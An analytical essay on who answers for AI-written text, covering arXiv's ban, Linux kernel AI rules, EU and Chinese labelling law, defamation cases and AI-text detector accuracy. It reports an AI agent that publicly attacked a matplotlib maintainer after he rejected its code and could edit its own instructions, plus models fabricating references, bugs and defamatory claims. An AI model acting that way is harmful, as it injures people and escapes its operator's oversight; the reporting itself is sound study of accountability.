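Gemini gave much higher scores than the others, averaging 4.23 against 2.30 for GPT-5. If it gave a paper 6 and the other two gave it 3, the paper went through to a human. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless" when the human expert suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results. ICAIS 2025, a similar conference described in *AiraXiv* (2026), also used three AI reviewers, but a human expert made the final decision on every paper. It received 114 submissions, 82 of them AI-generated, and accepted 42.

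Agents4Science required authors to report how much of the work AI had done on the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. In 23.3% of submissions, AI did at least 95% of the work at all four stages. The share was 14.9% among accepted papers, which Bianchi and colleagues took as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement.

That is weak evidence. The percentages imply that the conference accepted about seven of 59 such papers, or 12%, compared with 21% of the rest. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in nine if the two groups were equally good. *The Denario project* (2025), by a team with an accepted paper of this kind, counted only five acceptances. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). The figures also measure who did the work, not whether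 a person checked it.

The references are better evidence of whether anyone checked the papers. The organisers' software searched the web for every cited work and flagged those it couldn't find. It flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers. Some flags were probably wrong, since a web search can miss an obscure book. But even if a third of those papers were flagged only by mistake, more than a third of all submissions would still have cited something that doesn't exist.

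Each submission had to include two checklists, one of them about the use of AI, in which some authors complained that their models invented references. Authors also reported less human involvement in the analysis and writing than in the hypothesis and design, so the AI had more control over the stages where a person can most easily catch a false reference or a wrong number. In one paper, an AI reviewer flagged a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, which a co-author could have found by comparing the two.

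### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is a repository where researchers post papers before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. TechSpot quoted his explanation that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will, according to the announcement reproduced by FlowingData (2026).

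arXiv applies the ban only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check. 404 Media listed Dietterich's examples, which include invented references and remarks that the model addressed to its user, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. The Space Daily article that began with the model's remark about its sources would have qualified.

The rule spares arXiv from having to prove who wrote the text. An AI detector can wrongly flag a careful author's text, but a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a serious fault whoever put it there. Authors may use AI as much as they like if they check the result.

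The later stages of the penalty seem milder in practice than in the announcement. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review condition depends on the reason for the suspension and typically ends after three accepted papers. He said arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. He didn't say how many authors it had suspended, but said that papers held for review had increased even faster than rejections, which puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

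Better tools will also remove much of the evidence. Tay, a data librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that some research tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. These tools still make small errors in the details and cite real papers that don't support the claim. Somebody has to read the cited paper to catch an unsupported claim. An author who uses such a tool could submit a paper she has never read, and arXiv would have no incontrovertible evidence against her.

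arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, which gives each of them a reason to check what the others did. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, where it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. It also can't assume that everyone listed agreed to sign. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases in which a member posted a paper without the collaboration's clearance or an outsider added a collaboration's name without telling it. Kaitlin Durbin and Ben Touati had the same problem with their bylines, but arXiv treats it as major misconduct and would generally refer the case to the researchers' institutions.

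### Signing a change to the Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send patches (proposed changes) to maintainers for review. Each patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line in which the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The sign-off was designed to establish where code came from, so a contributor could sign honestly without having tested the code.

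AI makes even that promise harder to keep, because users can't trace which existing code influenced a model's output. The Linux kernel's developers kept the sign-off but added duties to it. Their documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026, bars AI agents from signing. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

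The first version also asked contributors to name the AI tool and model in a separate "Assisted-by" tag. In July the developers shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" because Brauner (2026) and others thought naming models gave their makers free advertising. In October the project's maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions it.

Few people had used the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relayed a count in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried it. Nobody knows the true share of AI-assisted changes, but one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. If AI had helped with half the changes, an untagged change would still have a 44% chance of being AI-assisted, so a reviewer could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

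Reviewers also learned little from the tag when it was present. Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel developer, complained on the project's mailing list that the tag didn't show how a contributor had used AI. It could mean that a model had suggested one line or written the whole patch.

A bigger problem was that the rule gave contributors a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In another exchange on the mailing list, one developer argued that nobody could prove an untagged patch came from a model, so the rule penalised only those who disclosed. Another replied that contributors who concealed it would lose maintainers' trust and face tougher reviews. That deterrent works only if the maintainers find out. It's FOSS had noted in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) that Sasha Levin, who drafted the policy, never committed to enforcing it.

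Laurent Pinchart, a Linux kernel developer, wanted a replacement rule. He argued that a rule tells people what a project expects even if some of them cheat, and that the kernel has always had to reject work from people who ignore its rules. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers too. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," he wrote.

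I think Pinchart had the better argument about expectations, although this tag was a poor way to express them. Torvalds's standard requires more than the tag did, but a maintainer can't observe a contributor's understanding either. The best available test is to question the contributor, but that takes time, and an agent could draft the answers.

Testing is another way to establish that code is sound. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds himself used AI tools to make sense of a reported bug in code too obscure for him to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. Because he could run the test, he didn't have to trust the model's explanation.

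### Making the work easier to check

The kernel's documentation applies the same idea to bugs that an AI assistant finds. For anything non-trivial, the assistant should try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. It then has to write a fix, test it and state what it couldn't test. It leaves the result for a person to send, because "the assistant must never send anything itself".

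A reproducer probably helps the maintainer more than a signature does. She can run it in a few minutes and, if it triggers nothing, reject the report without wondering whether the sender was careful. The last rule also puts a person between the agent and the public, although that person may still forward the report without reading it.

Some evidence suggests that reports are becoming more useful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), a maintainer observed that one part of the kernel had begun to receive more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. Better models could explain the change just as well as the rules could.

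Maintainers also have AI reviewers, including Sashiko, which now comments on patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. Tabba (2026) wrote in *Citation Needed* that it finds real bugs but also invents some on difficult code by citing hardware details that don't exist. Such a report can look plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported that the developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. That will help less if the models share misconceptions about the hardware.

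### Projects that refuse machine-written code

Other projects have stricter rules. NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI code since 2024, and System76 bans AI content in its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). The common reasons are poor quality, copyright and doubts about whether generated code respects the licences of the code the model was trained on.

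A ban is as hard to enforce as the kernel's tag, since a contributor can deny having used AI. Unlike the tag, a ban lets a maintainer reject an obvious violation without first showing that the code is bad, but it also turns away good fixes. That may be acceptable for a project worried mainly about copyright, because a careful reviewer can find a bug but can't find out where a model learned a function.

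The developer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty after receiving many false AI-generated reports, so people can no longer earn money from a lucky guess. The tldraw project, which makes a drawing tool, started automatically closing all code changes from outsiders, according to a Tom's Hardware report reproduced by SoylentNews. This policy avoids having to judge who wrote the code, but it also excludes careful contributors.

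Mesa, a graphics project, instead requires contributors to understand the generated code they submit, as Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) noted. Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, wants contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to credit it in the permanent record of changes, according to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list. Reviewers need to know about AI help before they accept the code, but a permanent credit could make the model look like a contributor who can be held accountable.

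All of these rules depend on having a person to reject, question or embarrass. They are less effective against an agent that contributes by itself, such as the one that publicly attacked a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib after he turned down its code.

### Who signs, and who can check

The table compares what a signature means in medical journals, on arXiv and in the Linux kernel.

| | Medical journals | arXiv | Linux kernel |
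|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Human authors who meet four conditions | Every listed author | The person who submits the change |
| What it asserts | Contribution, approval and accountability for the whole paper | Full responsibility for the contents | The right to submit the code and, if AI wrote it, that the person reviewed it |
| Who can check | Editors and peer reviewers, mostly from the paper alone | Moderators, software and readers | Maintainers and AI reviewers, who can test the code |
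| Cost of a false one | Liability for a breach of publication ethics | A one-year ban, sometimes followed by a peer-review condition | Rejected work and lost trust |

The Linux kernel project has the mildest formal penalty but the best means of checking. A maintainer can run a patch, whereas a peer reviewer usually can't repeat a clinical trial and has to trust the reported results. A false signature is therefore more likely to go undetected on a medical paper than on a patch, and a doctor might rely on the paper's result.

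A newspaper byline is weaker than any of these, because there is no agreed list of what the named person has done, and at some papers she can't refuse it. ICMJE's conditions would have kept Durbin's name off a story she had neither worked on nor approved.

### Does signing make people careful?

Signing a paper doesn't reliably make people check it, since some signed papers cite works that don't exist. The Next Web cited figures showing fabricated references in one paper in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate rose by about 65% even though authors were responsible for their references throughout. It is still low, at about 36 papers in 10,000, perhaps because most authors check, because their tools rarely invent references, or because they chose the references themselves.

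At Agents4Science, software flagged references in 56% of submissions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the conference attracted papers that AI had mostly written, and its software only flagged suspicious references. But they suggest that putting a person's name on a paper does little to prevent bad references when a model does most of the writing. Many of the human co-authors apparently never looked up some of the references in their own papers.

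Experienced people also sign work that nobody has checked well enough. In 2025 it emerged that Levin, an Nvidia engineer and kernel maintainer, had submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. The patch slowed part of the system, and neither Levin's sign-off nor the review and testing had prevented this. According to SoylentNews, Torvalds admitted that reviewers hadn't examined the patch properly, partly because it had no AI label. The missing label may not explain the lapse, since an AI label made no clear difference in the code review experiment by Singh and colleagues. One case also can't show how often this happens.

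How much someone loses by signing falsely depends heavily on who they are. Looking up forty references at three minutes each takes two hours. A physicist who posts a paper every month has good reason to spend those two hours to avoid a year's ban. Someone who needs a single paper for a job application loses little from the ban once the paper is online, and someone using a false name loses nothing.

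Both fields have responded by demanding more from newcomers. arXiv requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Linux kernel had nearly 800 first-time contributors in one development cycle, and Torvalds wants to make it harder for newcomers to contribute and to give low priority to people who don't know the code. An endorsement works because the endorser has a reputation to lose, but it also hinders capable outsiders who know nobody in the field.

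None of this shows that signatures are useless, because it doesn't include a comparison with similar work that nobody had to sign. Researchers could use arXiv's ban to make one. They could compare the rate of invented references in the year before and the year after May 2026, and do the same for a preprint server that didn't change its rules. If the rate fell much further on arXiv, the threat of a ban probably made authors more careful. Researchers would also need to check whether real references supported the claims, since authors could avoid the ban by running a reference checker without reading the paper.

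Signers could also state what they did to check the work. "Checked by Nora Lind" can mean anything from a glance at the headline to an hour's work. If she had to write "I rang the town clerk at 9.05 and she confirmed the vote", she would have to make the call or lie, and anyone who doubted her could ring the clerk.

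## Who is legally answerable, and what does the law count as human review?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the maintainers want a person behind new code and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

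Nobody claimed the agent for almost a week, until its operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his account of what the operator told him. The operator had instructed the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and after the complaints only told the agent to act more professionally.

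The operator also used the blog to follow the agent, because reading it was easier than getting messages. The operator therefore could not see a bad post before it was public.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right and champion free speech. The file's only firm limits were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

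Most of this comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The agent's public activity somewhat supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that stretch. But the operator could have ordered the attack with one message, and outsiders can't see any such message.

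In every version except the last, the operator gave the agent a blog and let it post without approval. The operator also left it running for six days after the attack and hasn't explained why.

### Who could be responsible

An injured person can't usefully sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice to a customer. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

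A comment from MJ Rathbun's account similarly argued that a boss can dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. That is wrong, because the operator could have required approval for every post, withdrawn the agent's passwords or switched it off.

The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, but must first be identified. In this case, the operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and had switched between models from several companies, so that no company saw everything the agent did. In the United States, Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub and the model companies to hand over their records. Many courts require some evidence that the claim is sound before they allow an anonymous defendant to be identified. An accusation of prejudice is mostly opinion,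 which American law protects, so he would have to rely on the statements of fact in the post that he says are false.

The publisher is whoever decides to put a text before the public. On MJ Rathbun's blog, that was the same anonymous person. Readers could easily tell who was responsible when Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the affair in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh called this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and could press the site to do better.

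GitHub hosted both the code and the blog. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, even after a complaint. It doesn't protect users from claims over their own posts, so an operator couldn't rely on it for text their own agent wrote.

It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects a model's developer, because the law covers information provided by someone else and a model generates its own text. A plaintiff in this case would also have to show which of several companies' models wrote the post, and why that company should have prevented it.

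### When nobody read the words

Suppose Lind's agents misread a court list and report that a shopkeeper was convicted of theft, when he was only a witness. No one reads the story before it is published. The shopkeeper can show that it is false and damaging, but in some countries he must also show that somebody was at fault.

In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Not having read the story doesn't protect Lind, since publishing it unread may itself be negligent. A court would have to decide whether a careful publisher would let agents cover trials without review. The answer would probably depend on how often her agents make such mistakes and how much effort a check would have taken.

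If the story is about the mayor, he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. That is much harder if nobody read the story, because people can't doubt a statement they haven't seen. The test comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which concerned an advertisement with errors that the newspaper could have found by checking its own files. The Supreme Court held that having the correct facts on file didn't amount to knowing the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to know. A court that followed this reasoning wouldn't conclude that Lind knew what was in a document just because Lind's agents had opened it.

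American law gives publishers a reason not to check drafts too closely, but they can still be liable if they deliberately avoid learning that a story is false. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper whose staff had avoided a key witness and a tape recording that might have disproved their story. A publisher who stopped reading drafts because they kept turning out to be false would run a similar risk.

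The best-known American ruling on false statements by a model is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint that didn't concern Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused him of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described his suit as apparently the first to claim that a chatbot had produced defamatory content.

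Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quoted her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist about inaccurate information. Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed the summary.

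Fault was the other main issue. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure, who would therefore have to prove actual malice. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman read the ruling as implying that a company doesn't act with actual malice if it takes steps against invented statements. Cason also rejected the idea that a developer is liable for every false statement simply because its model sometimes makes them. But Goldman warned that judging developers by industry standards could make later cases expensive, because the parties would have to argue about what those standards are.

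Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't excuse a company that spreads falsehoods. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quoted his comparison of OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who repeats a story while admitting he doesn't know whether it is true. The comparison is weak in Walters's case, because the journalist who received the summary had asked for it and had seen the warnings, but it is much stronger when an agent publishes an article to thousands of people.

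Unlike that journalist, Lind's readers would see a finished story on what looks like a newspaper's website, without repeated warnings or the court list to compare it with. A footer saying AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't persuade a judge that no reasonable reader would believe the story. *Walters* is also a single trial court's decision, which other courts don't have to follow.

Later suits concern statements that reached more people. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts as a result, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot. Meta settled, so that case produced no ruling on fault.

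In England and Wales, the shopkeeper wouldn't have to prove fault. He would have to show that the story had caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, and Lind would then need a defence, such as truth. The Defamation Act 1996 has a defence for people who unknowingly help to spread a false statement, but it excludes anyone with editorial responsibility for the statement or the decision to publish it. A company that only hosts her site could use that defence, but Lind probably couldn't.

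Another English defence protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. If nobody read the story before it was published, it is hard to see who held that belief. Not reading the story may therefore help an American publisher sued by a politician, but it would probably hurt an English one. English courts have not settled whether it would be enough to believe that the site's coverage in general is in the public interest.

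A court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted a false statement on X about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own. The order is only interim and leaves much unsettled, including who is answerable when the account belongs to a customer using another company's model.

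### What the European Union requires

Defamation law becomes relevant once a false statement has damaged someone, but the European Union's AI Act can require disclosure before any harm occurs. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

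The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the amendments the EU adopted that summer didn't postpone it. They extended the deadline to 2 December only for the technical marking of output from AI systems already on the market. A story that an agent wrote in July but a site published in August still needs a label.

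The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to cover politics, public services, health and consumer safety, at local as well as national level. One example is a newspaper website's AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. Novels and most advertisements don't count. The pool story would clearly count if the Tarnbridge Post were in the EU, and so would many of McClatchy's rewrites if the company published them for European readers.

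The duty falls on the person or organisation with authority over how the AI is used. Lind would be responsible even if she didn't understand the software, and a publisher remains responsible even if it pays freelancers to run its agents. Employees who follow instructions aren't separately responsible. Platforms that only carry other people's text aren't responsible either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

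The labelling rule exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. That may include somebody running a social experiment, so MJ Rathbun's operator might not have had to label the blog even if the rule had applied in February. Developers of agents have a separate duty, which also covers free and open-source software. The Commission expects them to design agents that tell people they are dealing with AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent had done this in its comment to Shambaugh, he might have known whom to contact, provided the operator had told it their real name.

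### Would a quick approval count?

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as doubtful sources, and does so in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, a written policy and cursory approval aren't enough.

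The table shows the likely results of applying these definitions to the pool story. The results aren't certain, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

| What happens before publication | Does the story need a label? |
|---|---|
| Lind corrects the grammar and presses the button | Yes |
| A second agent checks the facts and Lind skims the result | Yes |
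| Lind compares the draft with the committee paper and is free to reject it | Probably not |
| The retired clerk checks the draft and rings the town hall, and Lind answers for the story | No |
| Lind checks the story, then an agent shortens it | Yes |
| The site's policy requires review, but nobody reviewed this story | Yes |

The shortened story needs a label because any substantive change by AI after approval cancels the exemption. Publishers could easily miss this requirement, because an editor may carefully approve an article and never see the summary, headline or phone alert that an agent then makes from it.

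The Commission sets no minimum time for a review. Thirty seconds would rarely be long enough to check any facts. In two minutes, Lind could open the committee paper, find the main claim and confirm the date, which might be enough for a short notice. But she would still publish the false claim about the closure, since the paper doesn't mention Tuesday's postponement. The exemption depends on whether she made a real check, so she doesn't lose it merely because the check missed something.

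If she checks only six of the sixty stories, the other 54 need labels. If she checks none and relies on rules and complaints, all sixty need labels, however good her rules are. In practice, someone at the site has to look at each story before it can appear without a label.

The exemption doesn't require the person named in the byline to have done the review. Cleveland.com could have put Kaitlin Durbin's name on a story she had never seen and still qualified for the exemption, if an editor had checked the story and the company accepted responsibility. The byline would still have misled readers about who wrote the story.

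The site should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, which can be a person, an editorial board or the publishing company. These details can go in the site's legal notice. A reader harmed by a story can use them to complain, but they don't show that anyone reviewed the story.

Publishers who want more certainty can sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. Signatories commit to having suitable policies for review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). News organisations may rely on their existing procedures and professional standards.

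The code and the guidelines are in some tension, since the code calls for a policy but a policy alone doesn't satisfy the guidelines. The authorities are supposed to check that organisations follow the policies they have promised. But a newspaper whose procedure has always been a quick glance from an editor could argue that it may keep that procedure. The Commission's wording on cursory approval suggests that the argument would fail, though no court has decided the question.

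The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. Signatories to the part on labelling include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min and several Greek ones. OpenAI and Anthropic signed only the part on marking AI output, although both have published writing by their own models. Companies that don't sign can prove compliance in other ways, but should expect more questions from the authorities.

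Lind's best evidence would be a short record for each story, with the reviewer's name, the sources they opened, any changes they made and a copy of the version they approved. The copy would show whether an agent had altered the story afterwards. A list of sixty approvals within five minutes would count against Lind.

Breaking the rule carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If the Tarnbridge Post took in €80,000 a year, Lind could be fined at most €2,400. That may not deter a site that would otherwise have to pay someone to read sixty stories a day.

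### Is the exemption a good idea?

The best argument for the exemption is that it gives publishers a reason to review AI-generated text. An AI label reduces trust in a site however careful its editors are, so a site that wants to avoid the label has to review the text properly. Requiring a label on every story that involved AI would remove that incentive.

The exemption fits existing law, which lets someone harmed by a sentence sue the publisher whether a reporter or a model wrote it. A universal label would also appear on so many articles with only light AI assistance that readers might stop noticing it.

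The main objection is that readers can't see whether a publisher qualifies for the exemption. An unlabelled story may be a reporter's work, an agent's draft that somebody checked, or an agent's draft whose publisher is breaking the law. Most people want to know when AI has written an article, but the exemption keeps this from them when a publisher says it has checked the draft.

Publishers can avoid a label by reviewing the story or by claiming they did, and the claim takes far less work. An authority would need internal records to tell whether the review took place. Anyone may file a complaint, but readers have little reason to complain about a story they believe a reporter wrote.

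Human review may also be less reliable than the exemption assumes, since editors had presumably looked at some of the faulty newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues found. The Commission requires reviewers to have relevant knowledge, but doesn't ask publishers to test reviewers with planted errors or to report how often reviewers reject a draft.

A publisher could also name a junior editor as the responsible person and give her no time to read, which would put her in a moral crumple zone. The rule reduces this risk by allowing the company itself to hold the responsibility, and by requiring that whoever holds it has ultimate legal responsibility for publication, which a junior editor rarely has.

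The exemption is a sensible incentive, but readers have to take the review on trust. The EU could fix much of this by letting publishers omit the AI label only if they state beside the story who reviewed it and what they checked. Honest publishers would need to add only a sentence per story, though this would be noticeable extra work for a site that publishes sixty stories a day.

### China's rule has no exemption for review

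China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, apply whether or not a person has reviewed the content. Companies that offer AI writing tools must add visible labels to certain kinds of output and hidden labels to the file data. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's label. If Lind published in China and rang the town hall about every story, her stories would still need the same label as stories on a site where nobody read them before publication.

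Platforms must also check whether a text is AI-generated. If the file data identify it as AI-generated, the platform labels it that way. If only the user has declared it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only finds signs of AI, it labels the text as suspected AI-generated content. In the EU, by contrast, a platform that only carries the text has no duty under Article 50.

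A user in China can ask the developer for AI-generated text without a visible label. The developer must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling it, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The user can then edit an unlabelled copy, but must still declare the text as AI-generated when publishing it.

The Chinese approach is easier to apply because no official has to judge whether an editor read carefully. A publisher also can't avoid the label by pretending to have checked. But readers learn from the label only where the text came from, and a publisher who pays for a thorough review must still use it.

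MJ Rathbun's operator would also have been easier to find in China. The country's Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to collect the real identity of users who publish, so the platform could probably have named the account's owner. The same requirement helps the government find its critics. Shambaugh also wants a way to trace agents to their operators, and any such system has to address this danger. Platforms could, for example, hold the operator's name and release it only under a court order.

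### Why copyright doesn't settle the question

American copyright law requires a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture because Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as its sole author. The court relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that make little sense for a machine, which has no lifespan or family. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, for example, and an author's heirs can inherit certain rights.

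People can own copyright in work they make with AI, but only in their own contribution. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result. Someone who rewrites a draft, or selects and arranges generated passages in an original way, can claim copyright in the rewriting or the arrangement.

None of this requires Lind to check whether the text is true. She could turn the pool story into a witty column and own the copyright in her jokes without noticing that the councillors had postponed the closure. The retired clerk could review the story properly, ringing the town hall to confirm every fact, but he would own no copyright in it if he approved it unchanged.

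## Can anyone verify who wrote a text and whether a person reviewed it?

If the retired clerk calls the town hall about the pool story, Nora Lind can truthfully tell a court or a reader that somebody checked it. But the published story would look the same if he hadn't called, so anyone who doubts her needs other evidence.

AI detectors and watermarks provide evidence about whether a person or an AI chose the words. Signed records show who vouched for a file, while identifiers and credentials show who controls an account. None of these shows that a person checked the facts. To show that, the publisher would have to document the check as it happened.

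### How often detectors are wrong

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written by people before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Each detector missed at most two of 297 passages that leading models wrote from a short, plain prompt.

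AI-text detectors did worse when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, each missed at least 24%. A publisher might easily give its agents samples of its house style without meaning to evade detectors.

Chicago Booth reported that in tests by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the same three products were less accurate on passages under 50 words, a length that includes most headlines and phone alerts. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the same research, warned that open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI.

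Visokay and colleagues found that a newer version of Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, but caught just 71% of machine-written test texts in languages other than English. When Pangram doesn't flag a Croatian site such as Moj Kraj, that may therefore be weaker evidence that people wrote it than the same result would be for an American site.

A detector's accuracy can also fall sharply when a company releases a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts that an American science journal had published before ChatGPT and had 23 model versions rewrite them. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models, set them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and tested them on rewrites by the company's next model. The detectors usually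 caught about 95% of the rewrites, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

Training detectors on every model didn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, about 12% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one. A single detector trained on all 23 models falsely flagged fewer than 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, which they also tested, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram has since retired the version they used. Its replacement may do better, but someone would have to test it against each new model to find out.

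Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero gave a different label to only ten. Since nobody knew for certain how the reporters had written the articles, the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

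### When a person wrote it and a model edited it

Many writers ask a model to polish their own prose. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, simulated this by telling models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of old reviews of scientific papers while keeping their content. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI", although both could also have chosen "mixed". They detected 98% and 96% of the reviews that models had written from scratch.

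Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that detectors flagged AI-edited abstracts much more often. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the instructions. Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, whereas Saha and colleagues told it to preserve what was there. People call both "editing", so knowing that an author had AI edit a text isn't enough to interpret a flag.

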